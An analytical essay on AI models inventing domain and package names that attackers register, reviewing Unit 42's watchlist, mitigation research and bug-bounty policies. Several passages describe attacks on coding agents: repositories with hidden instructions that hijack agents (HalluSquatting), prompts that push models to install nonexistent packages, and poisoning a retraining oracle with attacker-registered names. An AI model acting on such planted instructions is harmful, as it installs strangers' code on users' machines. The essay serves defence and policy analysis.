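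The test shows that plain questions can produce domains that an attacker could buy, though fewer than 28, because parked domains already have owners. Netcraft also found that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, probably because they appear less often in training data. In its most alarming example, the AI search engine Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo login page hosted on Google's free website service. A search for unregistered domains would have missed that page because it already existed.

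### From prompts to a registration alert

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, describes a much larger and more automated search:

1. A program researches each brand's products and writes prompts about them, such as a request for the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. It discards prompts that are too similar to others.
2. Two models answer the prompts at three *temperatures*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.
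3. The system collects the web addresses in the answers. If an address works, the system checks the page for signs of malware or phishing and looks up who owns the domain.
4. If nobody has registered the domain, it goes on the watchlist.
5. The system regularly compares new domain registrations with the watchlist. A match triggers an alert and an inspection of the new site.

If the site is malicious, Palo Alto can block it for customers. Unit 42 prioritizes domains that a model produces even at the lowest temperature and domains that both models produce. These choices are sensible for the same reason as Churilov's focus on names shared by all five of his models.

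Unlike SquatGuard's placeholders, a watchlist leaves names available to honest users and needs no one's permission. But it also leaves attackers free to register the domains, so it protects people only if the inspection is accurate. Unit 42 removes a domain from the list if it finds the new site harmless. An attacker could therefore put up an innocent page, wait for the inspection, and add the phishing page later. Netcraft, in advertising its domain monitoring service, warns that criminals may leave a domain dormant for weeks or months.

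### What the two models produced

Unit 42 used 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, roughly 750 per brand, and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses. It doesn't name the two models, but describes one as a "mini-class" model released in April 2025 and the other as a "lite-class" model released that June, both built for cheap, high-volume use. They were about a year old when the results came out, and much weaker than the best models available then.

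Threat databases had already flagged 13,229 of the addresses (0.61%) as malicious, about two-thirds of them for malware. These addresses existed when Unit 42 checked them, although it calls them hallucinated. A model may have learned some of them from its training text, as models may have learned the names of removed npm packages. The addresses are dangerous to users, but an ordinary blocklist already covers them, so a watchlist of unregistered domains adds no protection against them.

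Another 809,455 addresses (37%) didn't resolve, meaning the internet's directory of domains had no working entry for them. The rate was 44.6% for the April model and 27.5% for the June one. Lowering the temperature from the highest setting to the lowest only reduced the rate from 43.1% to 34.6%. Spracklen and colleagues had found a similar pattern for packages. The small effect of temperature again suggests that most of the inventions aren't random slips.

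Ordinary users would see far fewer of these addresses, because Unit 42 wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, including models' tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the marketplace's "administrative dashboard", which encourages a model to give an address even if the public has no use for one.

Chatbots that search the web also make fewer such mistakes. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the chatbots searched, nearly all the addresses they cited came from the search results, and only 1–2% were invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found higher rates of 3–13% across ten somewhat older systems. Both studies count invented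 addresses on real websites, so the share of addresses that an attacker could buy must be smaller.

### A watchlist of uncertain size

Unit 42 reports that the 809,455 addresses come down to about 250,000 unregistered domains. TechCentral.ie's *Palo Alto Networks warns about 'phantom squatting'* (2026) repeated that number in its subheading. It doesn't fit Unit 42's own breakdown:

| What the model invented | Share of non-resolving addresses |
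|---|---|
| A path on a registered domain | 49.7% |
| A subdomain of an existing domain | 39.5% |
| The domain itself | 10.8% (about 87,630) |

Only the last group can supply unregistered domains. Several addresses may share a domain, so the watchlist should contain at most 87,630 domains, about a third of the number Unit 42 gives.

One possible explanation is that Unit 42 sorted the addresses by their form. A domain that attackers later used first appeared in its system's output as part of an address beginning with `admin.`, before anyone had registered the domain. If Unit 42 counted such addresses as invented subdomains, the total could be right, but its description of that group would be wrong. Or it may have counted hostnames as domains. The first group is odd too, because a directory lookup ignores the path, so a wrong path on a working domain shouldn't stop the address from resolving.

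### The published cases

Unit 42 measures its success by lead time, the number of days between the system first producing a domain and an attacker registering it. The number is negative if the attacker registered the domain first.

| Brand imitated | Lead time | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| A national postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A phishing kit that collected card details and identity documents |
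| A national postal service | 51 days | A copy of the service's site offering a malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | 45 days | A fake login page aimed at Bangladesh |
| A rival betting company | 40 days | A similar page, which the same attacker registered within 18 minutes of the other |
| A European retail bank | 35 days | A new registration of a domain that somebody had owned before |
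| A commercial bank in the United Arab Emirates | −11 months | A page that stole the logins of company administrators |

The marketplace case is the most detailed. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on the domain, including at the lowest temperature. An attacker with a phishing kit already prepared registered the domain on 31 March, and Unit 42's system detected the registration the same day. The malicious app's domain went on the watchlist in February and was registered on 10 April, and the system again flagged it within hours.

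Unit 42 advertises lead times of 18 to 51 days, but the shortest in its published cases is 23 days. The 18-day figure may come from a seventh domain, apparently for an employee benefits portal, which Unit 42 lists without a date or description.

Lead time is also a poor measure of protection because it depends on when Unit 42 ran its sweep. Starting a month earlier would have added a month to every case without making anyone safer. Palo Alto can't call a domain malicious before someone registers it, so the benefit begins only then.

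Catching a phishing site on its first day is still valuable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017), a study from before chatbots, found that a fifth of the abusive domains it tracked reached a public blacklist almost 100 days after they first appeared in internet traffic. Unit 42 doesn't make the useful comparison, which would be with the detection tools Palo Alto already had.

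### Did the attackers ask a model?

Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively exploiting invented domains. In the marketplace case, it says the attacker and the detection system reached the domain by "the same mechanism", a model's prediction. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, repeats the claim about active exploitation in a summary marked as AI-generated. CircleID, a site about the domain industry, suggested that AI may directly cause this kind of attack, whereas it usually just strengthens existing ones.

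The cases don't support this. The attacker behind the fake marketplace did use an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 recovered session logs and says they show the attacker using the assistant to copy the real shop, write the server code and build a control channel. Unit 42 doesn't mention any request for a domain name, and it doesn't report any victim who reached one of these sites through an AI model.

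The domains were also easy to guess. Most of the published ones combine a brand name with an ordinary addition such as "login", "business" or a country code. Security researchers call this *combosquatting*, and it is much older than chatbots. Kintis and colleagues found 2.7 million such domains imitating 268 trademarks in records covering almost six years. Forty per cent of them added a single word to the trademark, and the added words tended to come from the brand's line of business. A model trained on web text would likely make the same combinations.

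The Emirati bank is the clearest example. An attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025. One of Unit 42's models came out sometime that April and the other in June, so the attacker almost certainly used neither. Unit 42 is therefore wrong in this case when it writes that both models were released before anyone registered the malicious domains it found. It also presents the case as proof that models predictably invent the same name. But if this attacker thought of the name without these models, the attackers in the other five cases could have thought of theirs without them too.

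A watchlist could still be useful, because a list of names that attackers are likely to choose helps defenders whether attackers get the names from a model or think of them themselves. But in that case Palo Alto should show that an AI model predicts those names better than a simpler method does. It could make a second list of the same length by joining the same brands to a few hundred common words, then count how many domains on each list attackers go on to register.

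### A few hits from a long list

Unit 42 describes five domains that somebody registered after its system had produced them. That is one in 50,000 entries if the watchlist has 250,000, or about one in 17,500 if it has 87,630. The five are examples, so the real number may be higher. Unit 42 doesn't report how many watchlisted domains people registered for honest reasons, so outsiders can't work out how often an alert is correct.

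Some matches would happen anyway. Verisign (2026), which runs the .com and .net registries, processed 11.5 million new registrations in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 130,000 a day. The list is full of well-known brands and natural words, so a few matches in several weeks aren't surprising.

Palo Alto had an older detector that looked for imitations of brand names among newly registered domains. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020), the detector found 13,857 such domains in one December, 2,595 of them malicious. At that rate, attackers would have registered about 4,300 malicious imitations in the 51 days between when the system produced the fake app's domain and when it was registered. The comparison is rough because the periods and brands differ, but it suggests that the watchlist catches a very small part of a large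 and old problem. The older detector may well have caught all five of the new domains too.

### What it would cost to register the whole list

PyPI's administrators can block a package name for free and never have to renew the block, but a domain must be paid for every year. In April 2026 Verisign announced that the wholesale price of a .com domain would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November. A 20-cent fee to ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain system, brings a seller's minimum cost to $11.17, according to *.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026* (2026).

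At that price, 250,000 domains would cost about $2.8 million a year and 87,630 would cost about $980,000, whereas an attacker needs to buy only one. Some of the domains don't end in .com and have different prices. Domain Name Wire (2026) calculates that the wholesale price could reach $13.42 by the end of Verisign's current contract cycle, which would raise the cost of 250,000 domains to $3.4 million a year.

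Netcraft dismisses registering every invented domain as impractical, since models will always produce more. But Unit 42's list of 250,000 domains averages about 274 for each of its 913 brands, and registering that many would cost a brand roughly $3,100 a year. A national bank could easily afford that, though a credit union might hesitate.

But the 274 names come from two models and one set of prompts, and an attacker can choose a name that isn't among them. Kintis and colleagues counted an average of about 10,000 domains per trademark, and registering them all would cost more than $110,000 a year for each trademark.

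A company that registers an invented domain protects its customers only while it keeps paying for the registration. After that, anyone can take the domain. Verisign reports that a quarter of the .com and .net registrations due for renewal at the end of 2025 lapsed. Both bank domains in Unit 42's cases were registered again after an earlier registration.

### Brand owners and registries

Most large companies register few domains defensively. *The Guardians of Name Street* (Adjibi, Avgeditis and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 largest American companies by revenue and found that 447 of them had registered 19,523 domains defensively, an average of 44 each. Almost 200 companies had fewer than ten. The study left out domains that combine a brand with another word, which dominate Unit 42's cases, because the possible combinations are unlimited.

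Specialist brand-protection firms handle nearly all of these registrations and generally choose well. But Adjibi and colleagues found domains that received thousands of lookups while they were available to register. One variation on the investment company BlackRock's domain received 95 million lookups in just over three years, and nobody registered it. The researchers recommend using records of such lookups to decide which domains to buy, at about $15 each.

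Records of failed domain lookups would show which invented domains people request, just as 404 logs would for packages. Palo Alto sells a service that filters domain lookups, so it can probably see when its customers' machines try to reach domains that don't exist. It could check which of the 250,000 anyone had tried to visit. A brand owner could then register the few that people request and ignore the rest. The result would also show whether ordinary use of AI models sends people to these domains, which Unit 42's study leaves open.

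Blocking the names at the registry is harder to justify for domains than for packages. According to Domain Name Wire, the 2017 study suggested that registrars, the companies that sell domains, should run a check before letting people register domains that contain famous trademarks. A critic on an ICANN mailing list objected that some of the trademarks were ordinary words, and that the study had classed only 13.39% of the pages as malicious and almost all the others as unknown. Kintis and colleagues had themselves excluded Cisco, whose name appears inside "sanfrancisco".

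A registrar could more reasonably apply a short delay and an identity check to the few invented domains that several models produce for banks and postal services. But registrars and registries have little financial reason to do this voluntarily, since they earn the same fee from an attacker as from anyone else.

### Who gets the protection

Palo Alto has a commercial interest in this threat appearing serious. Unit 42's report lists the company's products near the beginning and at the end, and describes proactive discovery as the only defence that deals with the root of the problem. *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users*, a post by Singh, one of the company's product managers, presents the watchlist as a reason to buy its web filter. EBRAND, a brand-protection company, now markets a similar service. Palo Alto's commercial interest gives Unit 42 a reason to publish its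 successes and leave out its false alarms, though it doesn't make the findings false.

The same interest pays for repeated sweeps and for staff to investigate each alert, which a volunteer usually can't afford.

Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that Palo Alto helped to found. Members can quickly use each other's intelligence to protect their own customers, so the protection reaches beyond Palo Alto's customers. Members also have to contribute intelligence, and SOCRadar, an affiliate member, must share a minimum amount every week. Unit 42 doesn't specify whether it shared the whole watchlist or only the malicious domains.

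The people most exposed in the published cases were postal customers and sports bettors, many of whom would have been using their own phones. A company's web filter doesn't protect them at home unless their phone or internet provider uses the same threat intelligence. The postal customers would have been safer if the postal service had owned the domain.

Unit 42's report doesn't mention any warning to the postal services, the banks, the registrars or the developers of the two models. Unit 42 may have warned some of them privately. Because the report doesn't name the models, businesses that use them can't tell that the results apply to their own products.

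Unit 42 also redacts the malicious domains and offers the full names on request. Churilov had a good reason to withhold names that anyone could register, but attackers already owned the domains Unit 42 redacted. Unit 42 may have wanted to spare the brands embarrassment or to stop others from taking the domains once they lapsed. But a small organisation can't add them to its own blocklist without asking for the names first. Unit 42 did publish digital fingerprints of the phishing kit and the Android app, which let any antivirus company recognise those exact files.

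Palo Alto could tell each brand which unregistered domains the models had invented for it, starting with those that both models produced at the lowest temperature. The brand could then buy the most likely ones before an attacker did, which would protect everyone. Palo Alto would probably lose few sales, because models will keep inventing domains that no brand has bought, and its customers will still want a filter for those.

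## What model developers can fix inside their own products

Palo Alto's filter can stop a customer from reaching a harmful domain, but the model will keep recommending it. If the model is closed, only its developer can change the answer. The developer can retrain the model, restrict the names it can write, or make its coding tool check a name before using it. Checking seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, as long as it does more than confirm that the name exists.

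### What the developer can see

An outsider can test only the prompts they think of, but a developer that runs its own model can count how often real users receive each name, as far as its privacy terms allow.

A model developer that also makes a coding agent can see when the agent runs an install command and gets a "not found" error. Unlike PyPI, the developer knows that the failed request came from a model.

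The developer can also run a sweep before release, when attackers don't yet have the model. A company that trains such models can easily afford a sweep like Churilov's. The sweep gives the developer a dated record of which package names were still unregistered when the model invented them. That record is hard to reconstruct later, as Churilov found when he had to work out which packages had existed in April.

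### Retraining a model on its own mistakes

The 2024 study's attempt at retraining sharply reduced invented names but halved the model's coding score. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a method that does much less damage. It repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes code for a set of prompts, then lists the packages that the code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list.
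3. Training makes the listed names more likely and the missing names less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle starts again.

The training in step 3 minimises a weighted sum of three penalties, $L = 1.00\,L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{other}}$. The first penalty is high when the model gives real package names a low probability, and the second is high when it gives invented names a high probability. The third covers everything else, including ordinary code and punctuation. Each piece of text counts towards only one penalty, so the training never tries to make the same piece both more and less likely. An early version left out the third penalty, and the model became much worse at coding and sometimes didn't stop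 writing.

The researchers tested the method on two open DeepSeek models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters:

| Model | Invented share of packages, before | After | Average coding score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4 | 73.2 |

The smaller model's average coding score did not fall, but the larger model's fell by about four points. A simpler method, which only makes invented names less likely, left the larger model's coding score almost unchanged but reduced its share of invented names only to 13.75%. So a developer may still have to choose between fewer invented names and better code.

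The starting rates are high because the researchers picked 20 prompts that provoked many mistakes. They then tested the retrained models on two rewordings of each prompt, 40 in all. The result therefore shows that the repair still works when the prompts are reworded, but not that the models stopped inventing packages for other tasks. A commercial developer would need the repair to work for thousands of tasks. Spracklen and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to try the method on the largest models.

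The program also can't use the package list to check whether a package is the right one. In one example, after training, the model recommended `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` in place of two invented names. Both counted as real, but `wsgiref` is also a module that comes with Python, so most users have no reason to install it.

### When an attacker's package counts as real

The more serious weakness is that an attacker can change the list. If somebody registers an invented name before the developer saves its copy of the list, the program labels the name as real, and the training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning* and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. They advise developers to use a list audited for such registrations, which would be hard to produce because PyPI has about 857,000 packages.

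Churilov points out that his registration rate, about 1% in six months, bears on how often this could happen. But the average matters less than it seems, because an attacker would choose names that models give often, and the training would come across those names most.

A developer with a dated record from earlier sweeps could avoid much of this. If one of its models invented a package name before anyone had registered it, the developer shouldn't count the name as real just because someone registered it later. The developer could also treat all recently registered packages as ordinary text during training, so that the model doesn't become more or less likely to recommend them. Some legitimate new packages would have to wait for a later version of the model, which seems a small drawback.

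### Restricting the names a model can write

A model writes its answer in short pieces of text called *tokens* and picks each one according to a probability. *PackMonitor* describes a program of the same name, built at Tsinghua University, that starts working when the model begins to name packages in a `pip install` command. Until the command ends, the program removes every token that can't lead to a name on the package list.

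Suppose the list contained only `requests` and `regex`. After writing `re`, the model could continue with `quests` or `gex` but not with `ader`, and could end the name only once it was complete. More generally, if $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and the model gives token $v$ a raw score of $\ell_v$, the probability of $v$ becomes $e^{\ell_v} / \sum_{u \in A} e^{\ell_u}$ when $v$ is in $A$, and zero otherwise.

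The program cut the share of recommended packages that didn't exist from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero across five small open models. It needed no retraining and added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to the average answer. The models' scores on a standard coding test didn't change, but this is weak evidence that the program is harmless, because it does nothing until an install command appears.

The result is zero because the program stops the model from writing invented package names. The model must write something else, and the experiments didn't check whether the replacement suited the task. One model, CodeLlama, recommended 1,004 packages without the program and 1,514 with it. Some of the extra packages may have been useful, but others could be real packages that the user didn't need, and installing them would still add strangers' code to the project.

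The guarantee also depends on a complete and current package list. The experiments used a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. That list would now be missing at least 150,000 names, and a model restricted to it couldn't recommend any of them. Updating the list every hour would solve that problem, but it would also add an attacker's package within an hour of its registration. A developer could wait a few weeks before adding new names, to give PyPI time to remove some of the malicious ones.

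The researchers tested the program only on install commands in chat answers, not on files that list a project's packages or on coding agents. The program also doesn't restrict the lines of code that load a package, so a user could still see an invented name there and type the install command by hand.

Anyone who runs a model can add this kind of restriction, including a company that runs an open model on its own servers. A firm that builds a coding assistant on another company's closed model generally can't, because it doesn't control how the model picks each token.

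### Showing the model real packages

Another approach is to add information to the prompt without changing the model. For each request, a program searches the registry for relevant packages and gives the model a few to choose from. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares this approach with six others, using eight small open models and 1,000 prompts in each of four programming languages.

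Registry search did best overall, reducing the average invented share from 29.7% to 18.1%. Asking the model to review and correct its own answer reduced the share only to 25.6%, no better than making the model always pick the most likely next token.

Registry search reduced the invented share on average, but increased it by 12.7 percentage points for JavaScript. The share fell by 10.7 points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust, so a developer that tested only Python would have released the change as an improvement. Seven of the eight models got worse at JavaScript, and one small Google model went from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or the way they searched it.

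The researchers also wrote prompts that told the models to install packages that didn't exist. The share of nonexistent packages in Mistral 7B's Python answers rose from 12.4% to 65.6%, and registry search reduced it only to 41.5%. The skill containing `react-codeshift` showed that such a prompt needn't come from an attacker. Retraining a model on names from its own answers may do little to stop it from using nonexistent names it reads in a file.

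### Searching before downloading

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the paper on HalluSquatting, reports a simpler fix for wrong repository addresses, which is to search the web first. It examined 1,381 answers from Cursor's command-line tool about five recent repositories. The tool's addresses were correct 93.4% of the time when it searched first and wrong 99.1% of the time when it didn't. The tool decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but a model can hardly know the owner of a project that appeared after its training.

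Whether the tool searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. The table gives results for one repository, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clone" the repository | 6% wrong, 94% searched | 100% wrong, none searched | 6% wrong, 94% searched |
| "What's the git clone command" for it | 0% wrong, all searched | 0% wrong, all searched | 5% wrong, all searched |
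| "Print a shell command to clone" it | 90% wrong, 10% searched | 20% wrong, 80% searched | 100% wrong, none searched |

No user could be expected to know that "print" is safer than "clone" with one model and much more dangerous with another.

Two versions of the same tool show how quickly a product can improve. Spira and colleagues tested releases from January and April 2026 on that repository, with Gemini 3 Flash and three phrasings. The January version never gave the right address. It gave a wrong one in 65–75% of runs, depending on the phrasing, and no usable address in the rest. It searched in only 5–15% of runs.

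The January version gave a wrong address every time, whether the user asked it to clone the repository, write the command or print the command. The April version searched in 95% of runs when asked to clone the repository, and only 5.6% of its addresses were wrong. When asked to write the command, it was still wrong 60% of the time, and when asked to print it, 90%. These error rates leave out runs without a usable address.

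The comparison covers only one model and one repository, and it doesn't show what Cursor changed. Cursor rejected the researchers' report between the two releases, and there is no evidence that the report led to the improvement. Still, the same model went from never finding the repository to nearly always finding it when given the most natural request, so the developer of a coding tool can make such improvements without waiting for a better model.

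Google's command-line tool, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse. It searched in about 15% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it gave were wrong. Google controls both the model and the tool, so it could fix this without anyone else's cooperation.

Spira and colleagues suggest giving the model examples of searching first, or building the search into the download tool so that the model can't skip it. Building it in seems much safer, since a model taught by examples may not search when the wording changes. But a check in the download tool would miss the request to print a command, because the agent downloads nothing and the user pastes the command later. So the product also has to check addresses and install commands in its written answers.

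Even when they searched, the models gave the wrong address about half the time for one repository whose name resembled others. When repositories have similar names, the tool should show the user the possible owners and ask which one they meant.

### When the invented name already exists

A search helps because it can lead to the project's own page. Checking only whether a name exists is the easiest check to build, but it is much weaker because an attacker can defeat it by registering the name.

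*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a checker that looks up each Python package on PyPI and, if the package exists, judges whether its record looks trustworthy. In tests with 300 prompts and two open Llama models, the checker flagged 179 of 823 package names. About half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so checking only for existence would have missed them.

Not all of those packages were attacks. Of the 90 flags on existing names, 54 were for six names that real projects use in code, such as `skimage`, the name programmers use to load the scikit-image package. The checker reads names from code, so it probably often flagged correct code, the same mistake that inflated Churilov's early figures. The study shows that an existence check can miss a suspicious package, but it does not measure how often models recommend one.

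The second stage would also be easy to fool. It relies mostly on how many maintainers a package lists and whether it links to GitHub, and an attacker can arrange both.

When the smaller Llama model failed, Raj and Sahu gave the request to a larger one, which produced an acceptable answer in only 14 of 85 cases. They conclude that a backup model should come from a different family. This is sensible, but the larger model would also have failed whenever the checker wrongly rejected correct code.

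A coding tool should instead look at evidence that is harder to fake, such as the package's age, its real users, and whether the project's own site gives that install command. The developer can also keep a record of unregistered package names that its models have invented. If one of those names later appears on PyPI, the tool can refuse to install the package until somebody has reviewed it. An honest programmer may have registered the name, so the developer would need a way to unblock legitimate packages. But unlike an age check, the record would catch an attacker who had waited months and built a convincing page.

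### Repeated passwords and secret keys

Some answers that a model repeats are dangerous even though nobody can register them. Many web applications sign users' logins with a secret key, and anyone who knows the key may be able to forge an administrator's login. If a model wrote the same key into many people's programs, an attacker could ask it for similar programs, collect the key, and try it on live websites. A password that looks random would have the same weakness if the model also gave it to other users.

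An outsider could find such repeated keys and passwords with a sweep, just as with package names. But no registry issues them, so nobody could block one or claim it defensively. Each affected user would have to replace their own.

The developer could prevent this more completely than it can prevent invented package names. Its coding tool could generate every key and password with the operating system's random number generator, which is designed for this, and never use a value the model made up. This fix needs no list of past mistakes and would still work when the model changes. It wouldn't protect programs already online, so a developer that discovers a repeated key should also warn the users who received it, if its records identify them.

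### Whether developers should have a duty to search

The best argument for giving developers this duty is that they can prevent the harm with the least effort. A change to a hosted model or a coding tool protects every customer at once. Without it, each customer has to check every package name, and the least experienced are the least likely to do so. Unlike PyPI, the developer also earns money from the product that makes the mistake.

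A company can repair only its own model, so an attacker who had registered one of Churilov's 104 shared names would still reach the other four models' users after one model was fixed. That is a good reason for registries to block the shared names as well. Developers should still be responsible for fixing their own models, because 58% of the invented mentions in the sweep were of other names, which a block on the shared list would miss. If every large developer had the same responsibility, the shared names would also become much less useful to attackers.

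Open models are harder to fix after release. *PackMonitor* lists about 10 million downloads for a Llama model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies people already have. For those users, it makes more sense to place the duty on whoever makes the tool that installs the packages, since that tool can check names without changing the model. But many such tools are volunteer projects, and some users write their own, so a block at the registry would still be the only protection for some people.

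Developers also have little reason to publish their own errors. A list of invented names would embarrass the company and help attackers, and rivals that published nothing would look better. Companies do advertise progress on general accuracy. Spracklen and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 announcement of GPT-5 prominently featured a 45–80% improvement on tests of factual accuracy. That figure doesn't show how often the model invents a Python package, and a model could improve on general questions while still recommending the same nonexistent name. A developer could publish its rate of invented packages for each programming language, with the test method, and keep the names private.

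A reasonable duty would require any developer whose product can download or install software to sweep each model for invented names before release, keep the results, and make the product check a name's source before acting on it. The duty shouldn't require developers to eliminate invented names, because no current method does that for every task, and retraining can make a model worse at its main job. A developer that sells only access to a model can still do the sweep, but it depends on other companies' tools to check names.

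## What a bug bounty could pay for

A developer that searches its own models will still miss some invented names, so it might pay outsiders to find them. Bug bounties have rewarded similar work. In 2021, Alex Birsan earned more than $130,000 from bounties, largely by collecting package names and registering them.

### Why companies paid Alex Birsan

Birsan demonstrated dependency confusion at more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. He gave his public packages the same names as the companies' private packages, and very high version numbers, so that some installation tools would choose his.

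Birsan's packages sent him a message when a machine installed them, so he could prove to each company that his code had run inside its network. Single payments reached $40,000, according to Laptop Mag's *Someone hacked into Apple, Microsoft and PayPal*.

The companies could also fix the problem on their own. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in an open-source foundation's catalogue of attacks, explains that organisations did this one repository or build at a time. With pip, for example, they could replace the option `--extra-index-url`, which makes pip search a second registry as well as PyPI, with `--index-url`, which makes it use only the registry they name.

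Birsan registered unclaimed package names on npm and PyPI, which didn't require a fault in either registry. When GitHub rejected the HalluSquatting report, it likewise described letting people register unclaimed names as normal service. The companies paid Birsan because his code had run on their own machines.

An invented name usually has no such owner. If a model recommends a nonexistent package to everyone who asks about some file format, the victims might be a student and a bank who don't know about each other. The researcher also can't safely copy Birsan's test, because a package under the invented name would run on the machines of whoever followed the bad advice, including people who never agreed to take part. PyPI's rules exclude bug bounty research as well.

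A bounty like Birsan's would work in one case, where the registrable name is in a company's own code or documentation. Alibaba, for example, mistakenly told readers to install `huggingface-cli` in the instructions for its GraphTranslator project, and it could correct those instructions. Anyone who finds such a name can report it to the company without registering anything.

### What the AI companies pay for

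The bug bounties run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exclude reports that a model merely invented a name, but some of these programmes might pay for a report that an agent acted on an invented name.

OpenAI offers the most money. It raised its security rewards in November 2026, and a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex now earns up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But OpenAI rejected the HalluSquatting report under a rule that excludes most problems with the content of a model's answers. The rule dates from the programme's start in 2023. TechTarget quoted the reason at the time, which was that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs". OpenAI (2025) also lists "model hallucinations" among the problems that don't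 qualify for a number in the public CVE catalogue.

That reason is sound for a single package name, which a developer can't delete from a model like a faulty line of code.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. Qualifying problems include potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the report shows "plausible and material harm" (OpenAI, 2026). Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take discrete steps to fix them. The programme excludes *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It covers Codex and pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

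A researcher who reported only that a model had invented a package would probably get nothing from this programme. A researcher who showed that an ordinary request led Codex to run an install command for a package name anyone could register would have a much better case, since OpenAI could make Codex check the package first. The HalluSquatting researchers didn't test any OpenAI coding agent, so their rejection doesn't settle whether OpenAI would pay for such a report.

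Even then, one of OpenAI's rules could exclude some attacks. Those that use a third party's text to take over an agent must work at least half the time. In the HalluSquatting tests, the six assistants fetched the wrong repository in 20% to 65% of trials, so some of those attacks would miss the threshold even if the hidden instructions worked every time. OpenAI needs some way to exclude flukes, but an attack that works 20% of the time would still affect 200 out of 1,000 users.

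Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, depends more on what the attack achieves. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini. The same attack on Jules, Google's coding agent, earns up to $15,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that an outstanding report can bring the total to $30,000 and that the programme doesn't cover hallucinations.

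Google says a bounty is the wrong format for content problems and asks people to report them through the product itself (Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). Reporting through the product may be adequate for one bad answer, but it's a poor way to report 104 names that three other companies' models also invent.

Google also excludes problems it already knows about, a rule it set out when it first extended its bounties to generative AI (Google, 2023). The rule is reasonable, but researchers can't see Google's list of known problems, so they could spend weeks collecting invented names and receive no bounty because Google's staff had found them before release.

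Anthropic's exclusions are the hardest to get around. Its bounty excludes invented names, dependency hijacking and other companies' products, so even a working attack might not qualify. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, excludes malicious packages from its npm bounty. It also split its main bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

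### When a report is worth paying for

A report prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw and the company wouldn't have learned of it in time from somebody else. Let $a$ be the chance that an attacker would use the flaw, $n$ the chance that the company wouldn't otherwise have heard about it in time, $e$ the share of the harm that the company's response prevents, and $L$ the loss from a successful attack. If handling the report costs $h$, the company should pay at most

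$$a \times n \times e \times L - h.$$

The handling cost should include time spent on bad reports, because somebody has to read those to find the good ones.

Suppose a successful attack would cost users $100,000 and the company can prevent the whole loss. If attackers have a 5% chance of using a name, and only one outsider would report it, the report is worth up to $5,000 before subtracting the cost of handling it. If the company's own sweep has a 95% chance of finding the name first, the report is worth only $250. The company is less likely to find a rare name itself, but attackers are also less likely to use one, and a report of a name with a 0.01% chance of attack is worth at most $10.

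*Rediscovery*, when several people find the same flaw independently, makes a repair more urgent because attackers can find the flaw too. But it also makes any one report less valuable to a bounty program, because another would probably have arrived soon.

The formula also shows why developers might pay too little. Each of Birsan's companies would have borne much of the loss $L$ itself, but when a model recommends malware, most of the loss falls on the user. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore offer less than the report is worth to everyone.

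### What happened to curl's bounty

The best recent evidence about rediscovery and the burden of handling reports comes from curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the project's experience in detail. The comparison with invented names is imperfect because the reports curl receives concern flaws in code.

In September 2025, curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved more than one member. Most reports did not describe a security problem.

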